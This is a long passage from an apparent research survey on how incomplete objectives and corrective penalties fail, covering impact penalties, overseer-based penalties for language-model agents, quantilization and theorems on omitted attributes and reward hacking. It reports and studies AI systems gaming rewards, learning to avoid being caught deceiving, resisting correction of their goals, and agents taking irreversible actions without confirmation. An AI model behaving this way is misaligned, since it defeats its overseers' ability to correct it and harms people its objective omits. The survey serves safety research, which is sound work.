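The agent causes the side effect if the penalty's weight, λ, is too low, and doesn't do the task if it is too high. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, finishing ends the run, which makes every auxiliary goal worth zero. The unweighted penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, so reaching the goal earns 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving at high weights.

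The usual advice is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. The future-task experiments used the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. Choosing the weight this way requires no knowledge of the omitted factor. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. Another option is to change the weight while the system runs, which researchers have recently tried with language models.

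### Language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. Nobody can compute the best possible return of such an agent on a random goal, so they replaced the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models that score each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and their scores for a cautious alternative. After each step the weight changes:

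new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean step. α is the violation rate the user will accept, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ has no net change when one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate settles at or below α if the cautious alternative is always safe and the overseers' scores distinguish it from every other action.

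The test used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. These are the results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
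| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

The penalty cut violations by about 40% without lowering reward, though stricter targets lowered it substantially. In a separate coding test, the same method kept the rate of planted vulnerabilities close to its targets.

This partly solves the problem of choosing the weight, because the user sets a limit instead, as with constraints. But the method can adjust the weight only if it can detect violations after they happen. The overseers' instructions in the games also named kinds of harm, such as dishonesty and unfairness, and the cautious action was the one with the fewest labelled violations. So although the penalty has a general form, people supplied much of its content. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to rare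 catastrophes.

Side effects can also be limited through tools, since a language-model agent changes the world mainly through them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by whether it computes something, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. The rules cover these kinds of effect instead of particular harms. One rule requires the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. A run also fails if it changes anything outside its goal.

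Kovalenko and Redchych tested a small model on 498 simulated office tasks. It made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation and changed unrelated items in 10% of tasks. After training on correct examples, it broke none of the rules on tasks of the same kind. They then tried three methods of training it further to avoid specific bad actions, but none did better on unfamiliar tasks than more training on good examples. The model's habit of asking first carried over only partly to unfamiliar online shop tools, even when the tools' descriptions stated their effects. It had apparently learned to be careful with particular tools more than with irreversible actions in general.

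*The Helpful Agent Problem* (October 2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. With a penalty on harmful favours, the share of risky favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, down from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. The penalty made the agents less helpful even though it targeted a specific harm and didn't have to estimate impact in general.

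## The case that no list of corrections is enough

With an impact penalty, the system still tries to score as high as it can on a formula that people wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this is the underlying mistake, and that adding terms to the formula can't fix it once the system is powerful enough. The argument has three premises:

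- Complexity: what people value has many independent parts, so a short objective leaves some of them out.
- Search: a strong optimiser finds the highest-scoring option that the current corrections don't cover.
- Resemblance: that option tends to be much like the one people just ruled out, because it scores well for the same reason.

If all three are true, each correction leads to a new version of the same problem. People run out of chances to make corrections once the system can cause a disaster or stop them from changing it.

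### A wish with missing parts

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a specified outcome happen by any physically possible route. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck. A rule that she must survive would still leave out burns, trauma and the lives of her rescuers. The original wish sounded safe only because people don't consider plans they would find horrifying. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

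*Complexity of value* defines the complexity premise more exactly, as the claim that a system would need preferences containing a large amount of data to do the right thing without learning anything more from people. This definition excludes systems that keep consulting people, so the premise alone is not an argument against methods that infer the missing terms.

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that some single omissions from human values would be disastrous, which doesn't follow just from values having many parts. A mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. Another might seek the feeling of making discoveries without making any. He doesn't claim that every omission would ruin the future, only that there is more than one that would. These are thought experiments about minds that control everything, and they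 don't show how harmful an omission is in a system with less power. Theorems on omitted attributes address that question more precisely.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky describes a system that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and then to researching a drug that isn't on their list. When they penalise it for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine that will, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After one more penalty it goes back to harmless favours, and the problem seems solved. Later, when the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, it discovers that it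 could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

In symbols, the system starts with an objective U₁, under which its best option is X₁. People add a penalty P₁:

U₂ = U₁ + P₁

The penalty P₁ lowers the score of X₁ but leaves in place whatever made X₁ attractive. When the system discovers new options, the best one under U₂ is X₂, which differs from X₁ just enough to avoid the penalty.

The robot that switched from the vase to the rug had only three routes, so two large enough penalties solved its problem. Yudkowsky expects endless corrections only when a system searches for anything that satisfies its objective, there are too many options for people to check, and people can't define exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, people can check every square. Chess has too many positions to check, but a program can identify a win exactly, so nobody has to keep correcting its definition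 of winning.

As evidence, Yudkowsky points out that when a law bans a profitable practice, people often switch to one that barely complies, though he grants that people are poor analogues for algorithms. A comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko used warships as the fuel tenders that had to stay out of battle, then swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rules to weaken this tactic, but the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new tactic was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. Both tactics get damaged ships out of the way, which fits the resemblance premise, but one wargame can't show how often a blocked tactic is replaced by a similar one.

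*Patch resistant* gives a second reason why bad behaviour may return. Some strategies are useful for many different goals, so blocking one version leaves the system with a reason to find another. Avoiding correction may be such a strategy. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* compares this to how a person who doesn't want murders to happen would refuse a pill that would make them want to commit murder. A system may likewise resist a change to its goals because it would make its present goals harder to achieve.

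### Alternatives to a longer list

In the Outcome Pump story, the only safe device is one that shares all its user's standards of judgement, so it would choose well without a detailed wish. Yudkowsky's more modest proposal is to let a system use only the kinds of strategy that people have approved, rather than any they haven't banned. The robot that treats every unmentioned feature as off limits until it gets permission follows a similar rule.

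Another hope is to find safety properties that don't need a separate correction for every case. *Patch resistant* compares this with mathematics, where a system that could prove several very hard theorems unaided could probably prove others without further instruction. Human values may not have such a common core, but a narrower property that keeps a system safe might have one.

MIRI has also studied ways to weaken the search itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced quantilization, which Jessica Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by the stated objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how common each action is.

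Suppose traders choose each of 1,000 plans equally often, and the stated objective is profit. Of these, 900 earn 10 each and 99 earn 50 each. The remaining plan earns 100 but causes a market crash, a harm of 2,000 that the objective leaves out.

| How the system chooses | Expected profit | Expected harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the traders | 14.05 | 2 | 12.05 |
| Samples from the top 10% | 50.5 | 20 | 30.5 |
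| Samples from the top 1% | 55 | 200 | −145 |
| Takes the most profitable plan | 100 | 2,000 | −1,900 |

The crash plan is one of 1,000 plans for the traders but one of 100 for the 0.1-quantilizer, so the quantilizer's expected harm is ten times as high. In general, a quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as it occurs in the original distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the original. The designer doesn't need to know which plan is dangerous. Quantilization would also help in the burning building, since firefighters carry people out far more often than explosions throw them out.

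Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee for cases where the factors missing from the objective can only reduce its value:

expected true return ≥ expected stated return − k/q

Here k is an upper limit on the expected hidden loss from ordinary behaviour, which is 2 in the trading example. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions. *When to use quantilization* contrasts this strategy with maximising a weighted sum of the stated reward and closeness to ordinary behaviour. Closeness is a corrective term in that sum, but a system that maximises the sum will usually settle on a single action, and nothing limits that action's hidden harm.

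The guarantee disappears if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, and only copying the original behaviour has a guaranteed minimum. MIRI acknowledges that repeated choices are another problem. If the system samples from the top 10% every day, a particular pair of plans over two days can become 100 times as likely as it was for the traders, and a particular sequence over ten days can become ten billion times as likely.

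Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with faulty rewards. In one, the reward for a walking robot depended on how far it leaned forward. In all three games, quantilizers beat the agent that maximised the stated reward, but they clearly beat plain copying only in the walking game, and only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than copying in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. So the tests support limiting optimisation more clearly than they support choosing quantilization over plain copying.

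### Shaping desires too much or too little

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn as brains do, described a related dilemma in 2025. He considers a future system that plans using learned desires, which its reward function keeps adjusting so that they predict reward better. If the adjustment continues, the desires come to fit the reward's errors too, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. A system rewarded for human approval might then kidnap people's families to force them to approve.

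Stopping the adjustment early leads to the opposite problem, under-sculpting. The system's desires then depend on what it happened to learn first. They also rest on loose concepts such as "human flourishing", whose meaning may shift as the system learns more. A new technology could fit some associations of the concept and conflict with others. People would consult their own moral reactions in such a case, but the system may not have these, and its reward no longer corrects it.

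Stopping early also helps only if the system learns the intended desire first. Byrnes thinks it would probably learn to avoid getting caught deceiving people before it learned not to deceive them, because people visibly react only when they catch it. He therefore considers blocking some adjustments and allowing others. Human compassion may work partly this way, since people learn it around others but don't unlearn it when those others are absent. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, and in July 2026 he added that blocking adjustments is not central to explaining where kindness comes from.

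His account gives reason to doubt that further correction is the safe choice. More training on a revised reward can teach the system any errors that remain in the reward, but if training ends, nobody controls how the system's desires develop.

### Do systems already know what people value?

One reply accepts that values have many parts but denies that a short objective must leave them out. A language model trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people care about, so a brief instruction can refer to all of it. Such a model would recognise that blowing up a building is a terrible way to rescue someone. Some readers of Byrnes's account also point out that current models can reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, and suspect that people learn much of their own morality from culture too.

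A system might also generalise from a few corrections. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one. The designer could have the robot learn what the bans on breaking these vases have in common, instead of adding a ban for each colour. This would work well if the robot prefers simple rules, since "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But when people give reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits.

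In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky answers that the argument was always about what an AI would want, not whether it could understand human values. GPT-4o could presumably have explained what is wrong with flattery even while its training made it flatter users. Knowledge of human values makes a good objective easier to express, but it doesn't ensure that training will make an AI pursue it. Byrnes thinks current language models are mostly fine because they learn by imitating people, but expects reinforcement learning to influence them more over time.

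Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questions whether the search premise will apply to real systems. In a comment on the Arbital page, he says that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties is so clearly doomed that people are unlikely to build advanced systems that way. Developers do add hand-written penalties to rewards today, such as Xiaomi's length penalty, but training on such a reward does not necessarily produce a system that searches without limit. Carlsmith's *how human like do safe ai motivations need to be* also criticises a central argument from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith's broader approach is to control AIs' motivations and options well enough to use their work safely.

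### Does each correction leave less harm?

Another reply rejects the resemblance premise as a claim about harm, because the next option may be similar in form but less damaging. *On the fragility of values* supports this with the example of a system that maximises U + W, where U contains the full set of human values and W is some other goal. If W can vary by at most 1 point, the system never gives up more than 1 point of U to increase W. Leaving a factor out of U has the same effect as adding a W that cancels that factor. The maximum loss from the remaining omissions therefore falls as accurate corrections cover more of the important factors.

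A commenter there adds that a system may produce something without aiming for it, just as the modern economy produces carbon dioxide. Some omitted values may also be means to ends that the objective still includes.

However, the bound is useful only if the remaining factors are small and the existing terms are accurate. In Yudkowsky's example, leaving out boredom loses nearly all value, even though boredom may look like a minor detail. The essay concludes that values are fairly robust once fully spelled out, and that the fragility lies in defining them. If the set of options is fixed, repeated corrections may eventually remove the worst ones. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the options keep expanding, and experiments with stronger optimisers can test whether harm returns as they do.

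### What limits on optimisation cost

Critics can also accept all three premises but object that quantilization gives up performance. Language-model training already involves a similar tradeoff. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward a model can reach at each KL divergence. In its experiments, the simple method of generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score came close to that limit. This method also makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, so choosing the best of ten answers gives the same tenfold limit on expected harm as a 0.1-quantilizer.

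Accepting a lower stated reward can improve the true result. In the trading example, sampling from the top 10% of plans instead of taking the best one halves the stated profit but raises the true result from −1,900 to 30.5. The objection is stronger for tasks where no ordinary action is good enough. Byrnes expects that defending against out-of-control AIs will require strategies nobody has tried, and a quantilizer that samples from familiar behaviour would rarely or never choose them.

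## When leaving a factor out does harm

Yudkowsky argues that leaving out any one of certain values would be disastrous, yet the designer of a cleaning robot can safely ignore nearly everything in the world. Several mathematical results help distinguish harmful omissions from harmless ones. In most of them, an omission does harm when the system can take resources away from the omitted factor and use them for something its objective includes.

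### Attributes that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, which are numbers for the things a person cares about. The person's true objective U and a cost function C, which measures resource use, both rise with every attribute. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and every attribute has a lowest possible value.

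The person can name only some of the attributes. The robot's stated objective rises with each named attribute and ignores the others. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the stated objective is as high as it can go.

The first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose one unnamed attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the stated objective, which would free some resources because C rises with every attribute. The robot could use those resources to increase a named attribute slightly and raise the stated objective, so the supposed final state was not the best one available.

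The proof works however much the person values the unnamed attribute, but it assumes that lowering any attribute frees something the robot can use. In the room with the vase, the robot gains time because the route that breaks the vase is seven steps shorter. The owner may also care about the colour of the walls, but the robot gains nothing by changing it, so leaving it out does no harm. The model excludes such attributes by assumption.

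### Four attributes and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard.

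Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the four start at (3, 3, 6, 6). This state is worth 18 and uses 90 of the 100 units. If the stated objective is the sum of k named attributes, the robot reduces the others to zero and divides the budget equally among those k. Each named attribute then has a square of 100/k, so each equals 10/√k and their sum is 10√k.

| Attributes named | Final true value | Change from the start | Shortfall from the best result |
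|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −3.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 17.3 | −0.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 20 | +2 | 0 |

Only an objective that names the full list of attributes leads to an improvement, but this result depends heavily on the starting point. From (2, 2, 2, 2), which is worth 8, even an objective that names a single attribute leads to an improvement.

The harm also comes only after a period of improvement. Suppose the objective names revenue and engagement, and the robot keeps these two equal to each other and the other two equal to each other. It first spends the 10 unused units, which raises the total from 18 to 19.5. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, and the total peaks at 20, the best possible, when all four attributes reach 5. The total then falls, dropping below 18 once revenue and engagement pass 6.7 each and ending at 14.1. The stated objective rises throughout,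 from 6 to 14.1, so a designer who checked partway through would see a real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the results for every pair of named attributes, and the true value eventually fell below its starting level for every pair.

This omission does harm because the budget limits the sum of the attributes' squares. Raising revenue from 9 to 10 uses 19 units of the budget, while raising well-being from 0 to 1 uses only one. If the budget instead limited the sum of the four attributes themselves to 20, each unit taken from well-being would allow exactly one more unit of revenue. The robot might still drive well-being to zero, as the theorem predicts, but the final total would be 20 whichever attributes the objective named, so the omission would do no harm.

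### How far the true value can fall

The losses in the table are limited because the attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that, for every level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that any state far enough away in any direction either violates the constraint or is worth less than u.

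They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete objective can make the true value arbitrarily low. More precisely, take any level u, any stated objective that leaves something out, and any attribute it leaves out. If that attribute's lowest possible value is low enough, optimisation eventually brings the true value down to u or below.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of this model, shows how this happens with a smaller example. The true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The stated objective includes only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, the robot ends with happiness at 4.25 and a total of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the robot gives up ten units of beauty for 0.07 more units of happiness, ending with happiness at 4.32 and a total of −5.68.

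Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to produce this, under some technical conditions. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The compactness condition holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero. A linear budget fails it because one attribute can rise without limit while another falls and the total stays the same.

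### When optimisation ends below the starting point

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when omissions do harm. It is too weak because the lower bound may stop the robot before it does harm overall. For example, if beauty cannot fall below 0, a robot that starts at (2, 2), worth 4, ends at 4.25, which is a slight improvement even though the condition holds. If the same robot starts at (3, 3), worth 6, it does harm.

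The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any true objective with a lower bound. If u is below that bound, every feasible state is worth at least u, and the set of feasible states is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. The robot ends in the same corner as before, and the outcome is just as poor compared with the alternatives, but the condition now fails.

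Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unnamed attribute is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some unnamed attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the start.

The theorem about unnamed attributes then implies that, under Minimal Balance, a robot that fully optimises the stated objective can't reach the best state. Under Actual Balance, the robot ends up in a worse state than it started in. Both conditions still hold after rescaling the true objective without changing its ranking of states, so they apply to true objectives with a worst possible level.

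Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommendation example, no state with well-being at zero is worth more than 17.3, so Actual Balance holds from the starting state worth 18 for any objective that omits well-being. It fails from (3, 3, 3, 3), which is worth 12, because the other three attributes could still bring the total to 17.3. An objective that includes only revenue still does harm from there, ending in a state worth 10.

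Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, so the loss from destroying something people value would outweigh the gains elsewhere. This is plausible for a working household, but less so for a hospital during an outbreak, where the starting point is poor and even a crude objective might help. Neither condition indicates how soon the harm arrives.

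Neth also compares the loss from an omission with the loss from avoiding it. An objective that names three of the four attributes leads to a result 2.7 below the best. Finding out about the fourth attribute and pursuing the full objective is therefore worthwhile only if the loss from doing so is less than 2.7.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider the case where a person can replace the stated objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, these options don't help. Before the person can react, the robot might destroy a large amount of an attribute the objective leaves out for a tiny gain in one it includes, so the safest plan is to switch it off immediately.

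They therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from unnamed attributes only what it needs to raise the named ones. For such a robot, the person should name the attributes with the highest sensitivity. They prove that, close enough to the current state, any gain in this stated objective is also a gain in the true one. When the ranking of attributes by sensitivity changes, the person names different attributes or stops the robot.

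If the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 divided by twice its value. At (3, 3, 6, 6), this is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being. The person should therefore name revenue and engagement, and stop the robot when all four attributes reach 5, where their sensitivities are equal. The true value is then 20, even though the objective never named more than two of the four attributes at once.

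Another remedy is to make the robot hold every unnamed attribute constant, as an ideal impact penalty would. In the example, the robot could then use only the unused budget, and the total would rise to 19.5 and stay there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In the combined version, the person names the most and the least sensitive attribute at each update, and the robot holds all the others constant.

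These guarantees assume that the person knows the sensitivities and can name any attribute when its turn comes. They also assume that the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates and doesn't obstruct them. Neth objects that people use incomplete objectives largely because they can't measure some of what they value, and that someone who could measure every attribute and its importance might not need an incomplete objective. This objection is strong for something like community well-being, but weaker for a rug that the designer could easily have measured and simply forgot about.

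Neth prefers a less demanding rule, under which a person stops the system whenever the true value starts to fall, writes a better objective and begins again. The person needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be difficult to judge, because damage may appear late or have a cause unrelated to the robot. The rule also works only if the system lets people switch it off. Using several stated objectives at once helps somewhat, but all of them may omit the same unmeasured factor.

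### Every factor named, but with the wrong weights

Even an objective that includes every attribute people care about could do harm, because it could trade them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that rise with each of these attributes but may weigh them differently than people do. Optimising such an objective leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising any attribute requires lowering another. They prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, optimising some such objective will bring the true value down to a level η or below if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

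Their example is a restaurant run by an agent whose objective depends on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget for ingredients, it can serve a few good meals or many poor ones. Some objectives that rise with both measures are still highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely.

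The recommendation example shows how large the error in the weights has to be. If the stated objective is a weighted sum of all four attributes with weights w, the robot ends at a true value of

10 × Σwᵢ / √(Σwᵢ²)

The correct weights are all equal and give 20. If revenue has twice the weight of each other attribute, the result is 18.9, still better than the start. With three times the weight it is 17.3, the same as leaving one attribute out. With ten times the weight it is 12.8, which is worse than naming only two attributes and weighting them correctly.

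Minimum levels can protect against such errors. In a related approach, *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) replaces the single objective with a family of objectives, each with its own limit on acceptable loss. In the recommendation example, a rule that every attribute must stay at or above 4.5 guarantees a total of at least 18, whatever the weights, unless the designer forgets one of the attributes.

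Cross and colleagues also examine tests that compare an agent's values with people's values state by state. They imagine a railway junction with four settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent could agree exactly with people about the other three settings and still rate the collision as the best. They prove that, in worlds with continuous states, a catastrophic objective can pass any test that allows disagreement on some share of states, however small. The proof takes the true objective and adds a narrow spike at the worst state.

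Cross and colleagues show that harmful objectives exist, but acknowledge that their results don't show how likely training is to produce one. They describe the spiked objective as unnatural, and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need a probability for each objective that training might produce, which their model doesn't include. Based on their results, they still favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers.

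### Scores that cover part of the work

So far the system has cared only about its stated objective. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a system that training has also partly taught to care about the true one. The system divides a limited amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, and its evaluators score only some of them. The system behaves as if it gave each dimension this weight:

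- scored: λ × (weight in the score) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)
- not scored: (1 − λ) × (true weight)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score drives behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

They prove that a system that divides all its effort this way, and gives some to every dimension, puts less into each unscored dimension than the true objective calls for. An unscored dimension keeps the fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, while every scored dimension keeps a larger fraction. If the system gave an unscored dimension at least its proper share, it would have to give the scored dimensions more than theirs, and the total would exceed the available effort.

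If quality is the square root of effort and there are 100 units of effort, the setup matches the recommendation example. Suppose the evaluators score revenue and engagement at their true weights. With λ = 0.5, the four attributes receive 40, 40, 10 and 10 units of effort instead of 25 each, and the true value is 19.0. With λ = 0.9, the true value is 15.5. It falls below the starting value of 18 only when λ is above about 0.65.

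So the same omission can leave people better or worse off than before, depending on how much weight the system gives to what its evaluators don't score. Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as structurally inevitable, but their theorem compares the result with the best possible use of the effort. A system can fall short of that and still be very useful. They also acknowledge that effort on a scored dimension may improve an unscored one. For instance, careful reasoning can make an answer more coherent as well as more accurate.

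Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. If every pair matters, 10 tools add 10 dimensions of their own and 45 from pairs, for a total of 55, while 20 tools add 210. Evaluators who write three checks per tool would cover 55% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 29% with 20. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit. This doesn't follow from falling coverage alone, because many of the new interactions may matter very little.

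### Contracts with gaps

Wang and Huang adapted their model from work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employers can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the same research to argue that incomplete rewards are as normal as incomplete contracts. People who write contracts can't foresee every circumstance, and may decide that covering one more isn't worth the time. Courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more, much as reward designers plan to revise a reward after seeing what it produces.

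When an incentive leaves something out, economists sometimes recommend weakening the incentive instead of adding a term. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a school may do better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to add a bonus for higher test scores, because the bonus would draw effort away from teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might likewise need a weaker reward for speed if its reward for cooperating with other drivers is unreliable.

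Wang and Huang's model supports this advice. With λ = 0.9, the system that reached 15.5 would reach 19.1 if its evaluators cut the weights on revenue and engagement to a tenth. But this works only because the other two attributes still influence the system somewhat. A system driven by the score alone would respond to the ratio between the two scored weights, so shrinking both by the same factor would change nothing. The model also assumes that the system always uses all its effort, whereas a teacher or a robot with a weaker incentive might do less.

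Another reason people can work with incomplete contracts is that law and custom add implied terms. A person paid only for each box moved will still walk around a vase. If they broke it, they might have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and they would probably feel guilty. An omission therefore causes trouble mainly when nothing outside the contract makes up for it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to draw on these outside sources of norms. They don't think designers can build in a fixed set of values instead, because the right answer depends on the situation. People may not mind a broken vase if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients. But the patients may regard the vase as sacred and believe that breaking it will reduce their chances of recovery. In Wang and Huang's model, knowledge of such norms helps only if it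 affects what the system does, which means a lower λ.

### Simplifications that can't be exploited

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a stated reward and a true reward as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the stated return while lowering the true return. If no such pair exists, raising the stated return can never lower the true return, so the stated reward is safe to optimise in this sense even if it is incomplete.

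Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that the omitted details should together matter less than any single detail the reward includes.

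Even the safe reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Under the stated reward, a robot that cleans only the attic scores 1, and one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9. The true reward reverses their ranking, with scores of 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a stated reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The problem remains even when only policies that score nearly as well as possible are considered. For a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, a less trivial unhackable reward always exists, but a designer would still have to find it.

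Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts any policy with a low stated return and a high true return, even one that training would almost certainly never find, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. A hackable reward may therefore never lead to hacking in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a less demanding standard. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the stated reward earns a lower true return than a reference policy. If the reference policy is to leave the recommendation system unchanged, naming three attributes leads to reward hacking when the starting value is 18, but not when it is 12. This comparison is closer to what someone needs to know when deciding whether to use a system.

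### Rewarding a means as an end

A stated objective can also go wrong by including something that people want only as a means. A designer who can't measure a missing factor may introduce this problem by adding a corrective term that rewards a step towards the factor instead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can lead to the worst possible result.

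The example has three states. An agent that tries to leave the ordinary state succeeds, say, once in 100 attempts. When it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state and receives a reward of −1. From there it can move to the goal, where it receives a reward of 100, and then it returns to the ordinary state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step.

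Now suppose the stated reward for being in the intermediate state is 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Completing the cycle yields a stated reward of 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state yields 5, so the agent stays there and its true reward is −1 on every step. Any stated reward above 0.99 for the intermediate state would have the same effect.

According to Marklund and colleagues, this danger arises in environments where the agent can't reach the most rewarding states often but can keep returning to a promising state whose own reward is well below average. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general result to future work. The potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell avoids this problem because it gives no extra reward for staying in the same state.

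Learned rewards can develop the same fault. When people compare two short clips, they may prefer the one that ends in a better position, even if nothing good has happened yet. An algorithm that assumes they judge only what happens in the clips will reward the position itself. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Methods that compare complete runs, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, should be less vulnerable, because little reward is left to anticipate at the end of a run.

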